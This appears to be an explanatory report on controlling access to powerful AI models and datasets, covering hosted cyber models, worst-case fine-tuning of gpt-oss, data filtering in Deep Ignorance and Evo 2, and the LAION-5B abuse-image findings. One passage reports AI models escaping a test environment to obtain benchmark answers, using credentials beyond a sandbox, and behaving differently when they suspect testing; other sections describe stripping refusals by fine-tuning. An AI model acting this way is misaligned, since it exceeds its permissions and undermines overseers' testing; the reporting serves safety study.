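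A fix in widely shared software protects people who never had access to the model. For example, a hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows. This is a good reason to give large suppliers access first, but their fixes don't help with software the hospital commissioned for itself.

Cost can also keep defenders from using these models. One hunt for flaws in the Linux kernel with GPT-6 Cyber cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 potential flaws it covered. OpenAI paid for that work and offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. Anthropic has a $35 million fund for open-source security and has cut the starting price of its restricted model from $25 to $8 per million input tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

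Some security researchers object that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The 2% completion rate lends their objection some support. OpenAI can reply that Red exists for this work, and that loosening Blue would give the same abilities to many more accounts. This reply weakens as open models improve, because the restrictions then hold back defenders more than attackers.

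Academic researchers have a different problem, since they may want to study a model but have no software to protect. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that structured access could deepen existing inequalities between institutions, and recommends standard procedures for granting it. Shevlane suggests letting researchers run tests on a private model's inner workings without receiving the weights. Neither company's security programme is a substitute for this kind of research access, though Anthropic now also admits life scientists to Mythos.

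### Checking identity and stopping misuse

Daybreak applicants have to prove their identity and sign legal statements about how they will use the models. OpenAI also restricts and monitors that use. It said it would require physical security keys for individual accounts from 1 September, and it added identity and account checks for GPT-6 Cyber.

Checking a passport does not reveal a person's intentions, and a trustworthy employee can lose control of an account. A programme with thousands of members will probably have at least one who misuses it, just as a widely shared file will probably leak. But the developer can close a misused account, and the person will not have a copy of the weights. They will still have any exploits the model has already written for them, so monitoring has to catch misuse quickly.

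Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. This reduces privacy and may be a problem for companies that send it sensitive code, such as the code of a power station. Anthropic plans to let customers store the data themselves while automated checks run on it. Until then, some approved security customers who already had a no-retention arrangement can keep that arrangement.

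Vetting users also doesn't address harm that a model does without being asked. For example, an honest penetration tester's model could attack the wrong machine. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get the answers to a benchmark. In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 may behave differently in real work, because it suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested.

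Nationality proved harder to check than identity. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. The order showed that a developer can revoke hosted access completely, and that legitimate users can lose a tool overnight.

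### Who oversees the developer

Anthropic and OpenAI sell their strongest models, choose who gets access to them, and judge whether their own safeguards are good enough. OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune. A company that sells the access it controls may admit a large customer too readily, or exaggerate a model's dangers to make access seem more valuable.

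Outside testing partly addresses this objection. AISI, the evaluation organisation METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. They can contradict a developer's claims, but testing a model does not let them decide who gets access. Shevlane responds to the charge that structured access centralises power by saying that other organisations could make the access decisions, or governments could regulate them.

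*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers of access, administered by regulators or national AI safety institutes. The tiers are open access to deliberately limited models for learning, tighter checks for research and development, and vetted access to the most capable systems. A model would go into the highest tier indicated by its abilities, its autonomy, the field it works in or its intended use. This would separate access decisions from the developer's interest in sales. But the proposal needs regulators who can assess models quickly, and a national regulator can't stop a developer in another country from publishing weights.

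The June directive shows that government control needs safeguards too. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said other public models could find the same minor flaws. It had an interest in playing down the concern, but its request for a transparent legal process based on technical facts is reasonable whoever was right about the problem. The government later let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations.

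## gpt-oss and Evo 2, tested or filtered before their weights were published

Anthropic and OpenAI can close a Mythos or Astra customer's account because the weights stay on servers they control. A developer that publishes weights can't cut off users this way, so it has to deal with misuse before the release. Before publishing its two gpt-oss language models in August 2025, OpenAI trained one of them to be as dangerous as possible and measured how dangerous it became. The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, left certain viruses out of the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA that it published in February 2025.

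Developers who publish a model's weights cannot assume that people will use it for an agreed purpose. OpenAI published gpt-oss with a usage policy, and some developers label their releases "research only", but these terms only restrain people who intend to obey them. Someone who has the weights can also change the model.

### Why an open release cannot be recalled

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies" of published weights. Meta had already faced this problem when LLaMA's weights leaked.

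Someone who wants to misuse a model would rather keep the old version, whereas people who run old copies of ordinary software are usually the ones at risk, so they have a reason to install a fix. Other developers also build new models from published weights, so an ability that the original developer regrets releasing can persist in versions it doesn't know about.

Published weights also have to withstand attacks invented after their release, with only the safeguards they were released with. A developer can correct a mistaken decision to withhold a model by publishing it later, but can't undo a mistaken release.

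### Safeguards added at the end of training

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge amount of text. The developer then trains it to behave well, for example by answering questions helpfully and refusing dangerous ones. This later training changes the model's behaviour much more than its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research that describes the later training as a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

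Anyone with the weights can continue the training and change the behaviour again. Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive further training, but others have consistently undone them within several hundred steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.) A company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model on its own harmless documents.

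In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI criticise earlier open releases for reporting mainly how often the model refused unsafe requests. That refusal rate describes the model as released, but people had already published "uncensored" versions of other open models. The researchers wanted to know what gpt-oss could do once someone had removed its refusals and trained it to cause harm.

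### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The smaller one needs 16 gigabytes. The tests focused on the larger model because it was more capable.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's training methods. They produced a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI has not released any of these versions.

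OpenAI wanted to answer two questions before publishing:

- Could an attacker raise gpt-oss to the "High" level in OpenAI's risk framework? In biology, a model at this level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.
- Would the release significantly advance what open models could already do in biology? This is a question about marginal risk.

The table compares the fine-tuned model's results with human scores where OpenAI had them.

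| Test | Human score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | Experts: about 20% | Higher |
| Virology troubleshooting | Average: 40% | Higher |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 80th-percentile expert: 63%; experts' most common answers: 80% | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Median expert: 42% | Lower |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 80th-percentile expert: 36.4% | Lower |
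| Attacking five simulated networks | Not measured | Solved none unaided |

The model had extensive knowledge of biology but was worse than good scientists at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity. The biology conclusion depends heavily on the two error-finding tests, which use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Nobody tested what novices could do in a laboratory with the model's help.

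OpenAI also compared the model with o3, a hosted model it had already judged to be below High. Fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's biology tests. On the practical-knowledge test, Wallace and colleagues, who tested a slightly earlier version, put it one point ahead, while o3 is ahead in the model card. A one-point difference means little. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models were about level on average.

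Being level with o3 may have left gpt-oss only slightly below High. In July 2025, a few weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, another hosted model launched soon after o3, as High in biology.

The cybersecurity result was clearer. Extra training hardly helped, and the model failed mostly for general reasons such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and stopping too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

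OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent. One change added an error-finding test based on procedures that were not online. The review was a real check on the work, though OpenAI chose the reviewers and made the decision itself.

### How the comparison ages

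Early in the study, the main open rival to gpt-oss was a version of DeepSeek-R1, and SecureBio found that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then two more open models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out. OpenAI tested them and found them competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology, so it concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. As with GPT-2, the release looked safer because other developers had published strong models in the meantime.

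Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models for harm, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The comparison was cautious in this respect, because the underestimate would make gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

By late 2026, gpt-oss probably adds very little to what an attacker can get elsewhere, because newer open models have been released. But the danger from the same weights can still grow as people develop better ways to train and use them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their tools were basic, and that they did not try putting back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. Their results, which reflect the methods of mid-2025, are therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

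The assumed attacker's abilities are also becoming easier to match. The forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that the need for engineering expertise is a fragile barrier because AI companies are trying to automate AI research. An attacker with a capable coding agent needs less skill, though still some money and data. The post is about future attacks and does not show that anyone has used an agent this way on gpt-oss.

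Wallace and colleagues share the worry that small increases in risk add up, and warn that a series of open releases could eventually take the field past the High level. They think even small open models may reach that level if progress continues.

### What Deep Ignorance found about filtering

Besides filtering out some hazardous documents, OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining. The halving made no obvious difference, perhaps because half of a large dataset is still enough to learn from. Once both models had stopped refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut this way.

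O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried to remove the dangerous material from the training data altogether. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, using unfiltered text for one model and filtered text for the others. The filter searched for terms linked to dangerous biology, and either removed any document with at least two of them or passed it to a small classifier for further checking. The strictest version removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

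They measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tried a version that didn't show the model the choices.

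The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on dangerous biology and about as well on everything else. Most of that deficit remained after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a safeguard added after pretraining.

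Still, 10,000 steps is not much computation. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle may be getting good training material. The documents and questions they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding another safeguard after pretraining helped, but no combination they tested withstood both supplied information and further training.

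O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the passage hardly needs the model. That is reasonable for simple facts, but a novice might need help understanding a difficult paper. Their test can't measure how much a filtered model would help, because they deliberately wrote questions a non-expert could easily answer from the passage.

They also studied only small models that could not hold a conversation. Filtering seems to work for specific knowledge but not for general tendencies. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. Filtering could not make a model refuse to write spam, because writing spam takes no special knowledge.

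### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2 works on DNA roughly as a language model works on text. It learns to predict the next letter of a genetic sequence, and can estimate the effect of a mutation or write new sequences. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the version published in Nature, the model was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA. The Arc Institute published the weights, code and training data, as the preprint *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025) had announced.

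Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as humans, other animals and plants) out of its training data. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) quote the developers as saying they wanted to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease.

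The exclusion worked on the model as released. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI model* reports that Evo 2 produced only random DNA when prompted for sequences of the excluded viruses. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu, says that such exclusions left desirable abilities intact. That is true of most uses, but some work on human viruses is also desirable. Black and colleagues point out that limiting these models could hold back vaccine design, which matters most in a pandemic.

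Black and colleagues then fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses of the kind its developers had excluded, to test whether the exclusion would last. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect bacteria. The table gives two measures of how well each version performed on human viruses that were not in its training data.

| Model | Perplexity on 12 unseen viruses (lower is better) | Recognising mutations that evade immunity (0.5 is chance) |
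|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 before fine-tuning | 3.83 | About 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned on bacterial viruses | 3.73 | About 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 3.55 | 0.59 |
| EVEscape, a specialist tool | Not tested | 0.8 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so a model that guessed evenly would score 4. Evo 2's 3.83 is barely better than guessing, which shows how thoroughly the exclusion had worked. However, the researchers had also shortened the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have damaged the model slightly. Fine-tuning reduced the perplexity to 3.55, but the difference from the control was not statistically significant.

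The other measure is how often a model ranks a mutation that helps SARS-CoV-2 evade antibodies above one that does not. The fine-tuned model scored 0.59 without being trained on that virus. This is better than guessing, which would score 0.5, but far below the 0.8 of an existing tool built for this task, so an attacker would gain little here by retraining Evo 2. The fine-tuned model might be useful for more tasks than the specialist tool, but the researchers did not test this.

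Black and colleagues write that fine-tuning can circumvent data exclusion, but their results support the weaker claim that it can partly restore the ability to make predictions. They did not test whether the model could design a virus, the main thing the developers had wanted to prevent. However, they used the middle-sized version of Evo 2 and limited computing, so a better-equipped group might recover more.

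*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reported more pessimistic results. Models could recover excluded knowledge quickly in some cases, such as when generalising between closely related species. There were also signs that some of the relevant information was in the model before any retraining. A model trained on trillions of letters of other DNA may learn patterns that also apply to viruses that were not in its training data.

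GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that when the missing data is public, such filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them. The availability of the data may also explain why Deep Ignorance produced a more encouraging result. O'Brien and colleagues expected an attacker to have trouble collecting suitable text, whereas the genomes missing from Evo 2 were in public databases in the form the model needs. But the experiments used different models and measures, so they can't show that this difference was the cause.

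### Controlled access to biological data

If public data makes a filter easy to undo, restricting that data might make the filter last longer. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a capable model needs suitable training data. All six researchers who tested Evo 2's exclusion co-wrote it.

In a related proposal, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Science, February 2026) calls on governments, research funders and other organisations to restrict a narrow set of pathogen data, keep almost everything else open and review the restrictions regularly. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the scheme would have five levels, 0 to 4, modelled on laboratory safety levels, and would restrict about 1% of biological data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed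 handling some data this way, much as hospitals handle sensitive health records.

Restricting one per cent of data would affect some fields much more than others. A plant geneticist might never notice the restrictions, while a virologist might need permission for much of their work. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, raises the possibility of delays in an emergency. In an outbreak, scientists in many countries need a new virus's genome within days, so the restrictions would need an emergency exception that works quickly.

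Restrictions also come too late for data that is already public, because nobody can recall a downloaded genome or model. They could be more effective for data from future experiments, especially those measuring how mutations change a pathogen's behaviour, but the chance of a leak grows with the number of approved researchers, as it did with LLaMA. BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls* argues that controls could gain meaningful time, but notes that nobody is doing the empirical work to confirm this.

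Other proposals would control the tools as well, or have different aims. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would sort tools by risk and check whether users of the riskier ones are legitimate, which would also make it possible to oversee their use. This suits hosted tools better than downloadable ones. Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) proposes managed access to American biological data, partly because so much of it is in separate, incompatible collections. Managed access could increase sharing of some of that data.

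### Testing and filtering as grounds for release

Filtering training data changes the knowledge a model contains, and the change remains after the developer has lost control of the weights. Testing can show whether the filter and other safeguards have worked. A developer considering an open release needs both if the danger comes from specialised knowledge. If the danger comes from general ability, as with gpt-oss's performance in cybersecurity, there may be no set of documents to remove, so the decision whether to release the weights depends on testing.

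A weak simulated attack will make almost any model look safe. OpenAI could use its own training methods and a large computing budget to simulate a strong one, but a university laboratory that wants to publish a model usually has neither. Black and colleagues therefore call for "rule-out" tests, sensitive enough that a failure to find a dangerous ability is good evidence that the model doesn't have it. Such tests don't yet exist for DNA models. Ideally, one test would work for many models, so that each laboratory need not invent its own.

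The developer should also leave a margin for better attacks. A hosted model can launch just below a danger level because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it later. An open model released just below that level may cross it when someone finds a better way to train the model. OpenAI's study gives good reasons to think that gpt-oss was below High in August 2025, but it doesn't estimate how long it would stay there.

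Black and colleagues published their test of Evo 2 nine months after the model came out. They wrote that nobody had previously measured how much of the excluded ability an attacker could restore, and they found a modest recovery. If the recovery had been complete, the Arc Institute could have used the result for its next model but could have done nothing about the copies of Evo 2 that people already had.

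## LAION-5B, a research dataset used in products

The Arc Institute decided what to leave out of Evo 2's training data before it trained the model. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, gathered images from across the public web for LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models. By contrast, it left in most of the images that looked unsafe, though it tagged them and told people to use the dataset only for research. Companies built products with it anyway. In December 2023 a Stanford study found that the dataset contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material.

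LAION-5B consists of about 5.85 billion links to images, each with a caption. It does not contain the images, so anyone training a model on it must download them from the websites that host them. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), who describe the dataset in *LAION-5B*, estimate that ten machines could download the images in a week. They built the dataset because the companies with the best image models kept their training data private, which left most researchers unable to study how such models learn.

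### How filters assembled the dataset

People couldn't look through billions of images, so LAION used a model to choose them. LAION started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and picked out images with alt text, which describes a picture for people who can't see it. This produced about 50 billion pairs of images and alt text.

LAION then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers. A picture and an accurate description of it produce similar lists. For two lists a and b, LAION measured the similarity as the cosine of the angle between them:

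(a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. LAION removed about 90% of the pairs by dropping English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs that scored below 0.26.

This test shows whether a caption fits its image, but an illegal image can have an accurate caption. LAION therefore also used CLIP to try to remove illegal content, and scored each remaining image for how likely it was to be unsafe to view. It tagged about 3% as unsafe but left them in the dataset by default, so that researchers could study them and users could decide what to exclude.

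The University of Washington told the LAION-5B team that it needed no formal ethics review because the data was already public, and reviewers for the conference that published the paper found no serious ethical issues.

### The notice and the licence

Schuhmann and colleagues call LAION-5B a "research artefact" and recommend it for academic use only. They write that using it as it stands to put models into production is "neither safe nor responsible".

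*LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the announcement on LAION's website, advised against using the dataset for finished industrial products, but put the links and captions under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY 4.0, "which poses no particular restriction". That licence allows commercial use as long as the user credits the source, so a company could ignore LAION's advice without breaking it. The images themselves remained under their owners' copyright.

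The paper also weakened its advice by citing Stability AI's public image generator, Stable Diffusion, as evidence that the dataset was useful. Stability AI was one of the dataset's sponsors.

### Warnings before the Stanford study

In 2021 LAION had released a smaller dataset, LAION-400M, with about 414 million pairs. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe examined it within weeks in *Multimodal datasets* (2021). LAION's search page returned pornography for ordinary words such as "Nigerian" or "aunty", and some of the images they found showed rape.

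The researchers also searched the captions. Of 34,516 entries that contained "Desi", a word for South Asian people and culture, 34.1% also had a sexual or violent term in the caption or web address. LAION's filter had rated most of these as unlikely to be unsafe. The count may be too high, because one of the terms was "hot". If the search matched parts of words, it would have caught many innocent pictures with "photo" in the caption. They acknowledged that their method was crude, and the images they saw are stronger evidence than the count.

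LAION took the criticism seriously but responded mainly by labeling its data better. It improved its tags and agreed in the documentation that the data was suitable only for academic work. It also released LAION-5B, which was 14 times as large as the earlier dataset.

LAION also knew that some of the links might lead to illegal material. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes LAION's lead engineer, who wrote in a public chat in 2021 that the organization had tried to remove such material but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone reported a disturbing caption to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset. Seven months later, one of LAION-5B's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed the entry anyway.

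### From the dataset to Stable Diffusion's users

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, including images that another model had rated as attractive. The company Runway released version 1.5, which other people then modified. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory estimated that there were thousands of these modified models.

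A person who typed a request into an app built on a model trained on LAION-5B had no reason to read the dataset's documentation. They could not have acted on it anyway, because the model had already been trained.

The people who trained models on LAION data could have acted on the problems in it. Google trained the first version of its image generator Imagen partly on LAION-400M. According to the Stanford study, as quoted by 404 Media, Imagen's developers audited the dataset, found pornography and racist slurs, and judged it unfit for public use. Google says it never released that version and used no LAION data in later ones.

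Thiel says the first Stable Diffusion models were trained on a broad selection that included images LAION had tagged as unsafe. Stability AI told 404 Media that it trained its own models on a filtered subset, and that Runway, not Stability AI, released version 1.5. The two accounts may be about different versions of the model.

### The Stanford study

Viewing or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in the United States, and most researchers have no exemption. Thiel's team therefore had to search LAION-5B without looking at the images it found. It relied mainly on fingerprints, short codes that a program calculates from an image. Child protection organisations keep databases of fingerprints from abuse images they have identified.

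Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods, which he explained in the interview:

1. The team took entries that LAION's classifier had rated as probably unsafe and sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetched each image and compared its fingerprint with known ones. This kind of fingerprint can still match after small changes to the image.
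2. The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images, to confirm or reject them.
3. It looked for other entries similar to the confirmed ones and had PhotoDNA check those too.
4. A classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn looked for abuse images that were not yet in any database. The Canadian centre reviewed the most likely ones.
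5. The team compared exact fingerprints stored with the dataset against a database in the United States. An exact fingerprint no longer matches if anything in the image has changed.

The study found 3,226 suspected instances of child abuse imagery, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. The others may also be abuse images. The confirmed ones make up only about one entry in 5.8 million, but each image can harm a real victim again whenever someone copies or uses it. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers reported the links to child protection organisations in the United States and Canada, and that removal of the images had begun.

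LAION-5B probably linked to more abuse images than Thiel's team found. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate as the others, the original total would have been about 40% higher than the team's count. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the total was two to five times what he had found. Images that were offline by 2023 could still have been used to train models in 2022.

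According to the study, the illegal images probably had some influence on Stable Diffusion. However, a model might produce abuse images even if its training data contained none, because it can combine what it has learned about children and about sexual activity. The study described images that appeared repeatedly as a particular concern, because they could reinforce the likeness of a specific victim.

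### Withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

LAION (2023) announced on 19 December that it was temporarily withdrawing its datasets. It later complained that it had learned of the study from the press a day before publication, whereas security researchers normally warn an organisation first. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION. The complaint is reasonable because a private warning would have let LAION withdraw the dataset before the public knew what was in it.

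If LAION had deleted only the illegal links and published the rest, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions and obtained a list of exactly what had been removed. Thiel told 404 Media that he had begun the study hoping to clean the datasets but now thought they should be scrapped. LAION removed tens of millions of other entries along with the illegal links, so that a comparison does not show which ones were illegal.

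LAION (2024) reports that it received 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, as well as a list from Thiel. It found the links by comparing these with fingerprints of its own images, which it had calculated in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so nobody at LAION had to open a link. LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion pairs.

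| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3,226 | Suspected instances found by Stanford | 404 Media |
| 1,008 | Those that outside organisations confirmed | 404 Media |
| 2,236 | Links that LAION matched and removed, including the 1,008 | LAION |

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on links to abuse images known to its partners. It points out that many of the links were probably dead, so the number that still led to an image may have been much lower. But the figure is not an upper bound on all the abuse images in the dataset, because LAION matched exact fingerprints, which miss resized copies of known images, and no database includes images that nobody has reported. The matches from the separate lists add up to 2,861 rather than 2,236, presumably because some images were on more than one list.

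LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly revealing private information about children. The stricter of the two versions of Re-LAION-5B also leaves out most sexual content, which reduced the dataset by about 3%. If LAION had made that version the standard in 2022, researchers would still have had well over five billion pairs.

### Old copies and trained models

A laboratory with an old copy can clean it by deleting everything that is missing from Re-LAION-5B. LAION urged everyone to do this or switch to the new version, but it can't force them to, and it can't know who still has the old version because it offered the dataset openly.

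Removing links from the dataset does not change a model already trained on it, because the linked images have influenced the model's weights. A developer who wants to be sure of removing that influence has to train a new model on clean data.

Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. At the end of December 2023, he knew of no platform that had removed a trained model. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reported in September that Runway had recently removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face.

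As with LLaMA, existing copies kept working. In November 2024, Thorn found in a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024) that models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate abuse images in offenders' dark-web communities.

Governments can sometimes order a company to delete a model, which can work when that company holds the only copy. By the end of 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission had imposed this penalty in five cases, against companies that had built models on improperly obtained data.

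### What a research-only label can do

A "research only" label can warn people of a danger, bind them legally, or prevent them from using the artefact for anything but research. LAION's notice warned people but did little to bind them legally or prevent other uses.

| Function | LAION-5B, 2022 | Re-LAION-5B, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Clear warnings in the paper and announcement | Similar warnings |
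| Binding | Licence allowed commercial use | Licence allows commercial use, but applicants agree to research use |
| Preventing | Open download; most unsafe images tagged but not removed | Applicants state their affiliation; LAION removed known illegal links |

A warning works when the reader can act on it and wants to. A beginner who downloads an image generator can do little about its training data and cannot judge how that data was filtered.

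A licence that banned commercial use might have achieved more, because companies such as Stability AI and Runway are easy to identify and have lawyers who review licences. It would not have stopped anonymous offenders, just as LLaMA's research licence did not stop the model from leaking. The ban also might not have covered models trained on the images, since LAION owned only the list of links and captions.

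Re-LAION-5B still has conflicting terms. LAION "strongly" advises against using it for products, but the dataset's Apache 2.0 licence permits that. The agreement that applicants accept may bind them, but someone who gets a copy from an applicant has not accepted it. The application form should at least give LAION a list of people to contact if it has to withdraw the dataset again.

A research purpose can also give a dataset's maker legal protection without restricting the dataset's users. In 2023 a German photographer asked LAION to exclude his pictures, and LAION billed him $979 for making what it called an unjustified claim. He sued, and in September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled that German copyright law allowed LAION to copy his picture for scientific research. The court did not think it mattered that companies could also use the dataset to train commercial models.

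Prevention requires controlling either a dataset's contents or who receives it. Controlling the contents would have been fairly simple here. Thiel thinks LAION could have removed nearly all the known abuse images while collecting the data if it had worked with a child protection organisation. That would have protected people who never read the notice, including the victims.

### The case for open datasets

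Thiel could do the study only because LAION had published its data. He suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders can't check the ones whose training data is private. LAION gives another good reason to publish datasets, which is that researchers can't fully reproduce a study of a model without knowing what the model was trained on.

Publishing the data did not lead to a quick inspection, however. LAION-5B had been public for almost 21 months when the study came out. Most people cannot legally search for abuse images, and the team needed PhotoDNA and a partner allowed to verify the results. Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist had said people had spent a lot of time looking for such material and found none.

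LAION was not the only organisation to publish such images by accident. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported finding abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset used to train programs that detect nudity. The dataset had been available to download since June 2019. The website that offered it no longer carries the images the centre identified.

Thiel has said that a dataset scraped from the whole internet should have stayed within a research operation, or at least received much more rigorous attention before its release. Restricting access to vetted researchers would keep much of the benefit of openness, if they include independent auditors as well as people who want to train models.

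Keeping the data secret would be worse, because a company that publishes nothing about its data may have the same images in it and never have to answer for them. LAION faced criticism because it had let people examine its data. Thiel notes that the improvements in newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with some loss of transparency about their training.

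## How to stage, secure and document a release

LAION put its whole dataset online at once, so it had no later stage at which to catch problems. The following invented example combines problems that real projects had and shows how a developer could stage a release.

A university group has fine-tuned an open 7-billion-parameter language model to help tenants understand letters from their landlords. It wants to publish the model's weights, the 40,000 donated letters it used as training data, and an agent with a web interface. A tenant uploads a letter, and the agent explains it, looks up the housing rules and emails a reply to the landlord. So far, only the 12 people who built the agent have used it.

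The group can release different components in different ways. Basdevant and colleagues distinguish an open model from an open system, which also includes an interface and safeguards, and treat openness as a separate choice for each component. For this group, the most important consideration is whether it can reverse a release. It can switch off an agent on its own server in seconds, but it can't recall weights or letters that people have downloaded. It should therefore let outsiders use the hosted agent first and publish the files later.

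### Four stages

| | Internal | Named testers | Gated | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets what | The 12 builders use everything | 30 housing advisers use the hosted agent | 500 tenants use the hosted agent; 40 approved researchers get the weights and letters | Anyone can use the agent and download the files |
| Entry test | The group has written a threat model and turned on the protective settings | Colleagues from another department fail to break in during a week of trying | 1,000 sessions pass without an unauthorised action; tests of the weights and letters find no serious problem | Beginners install the agent without exposing it; the group has fixed every serious flaw it knows of |
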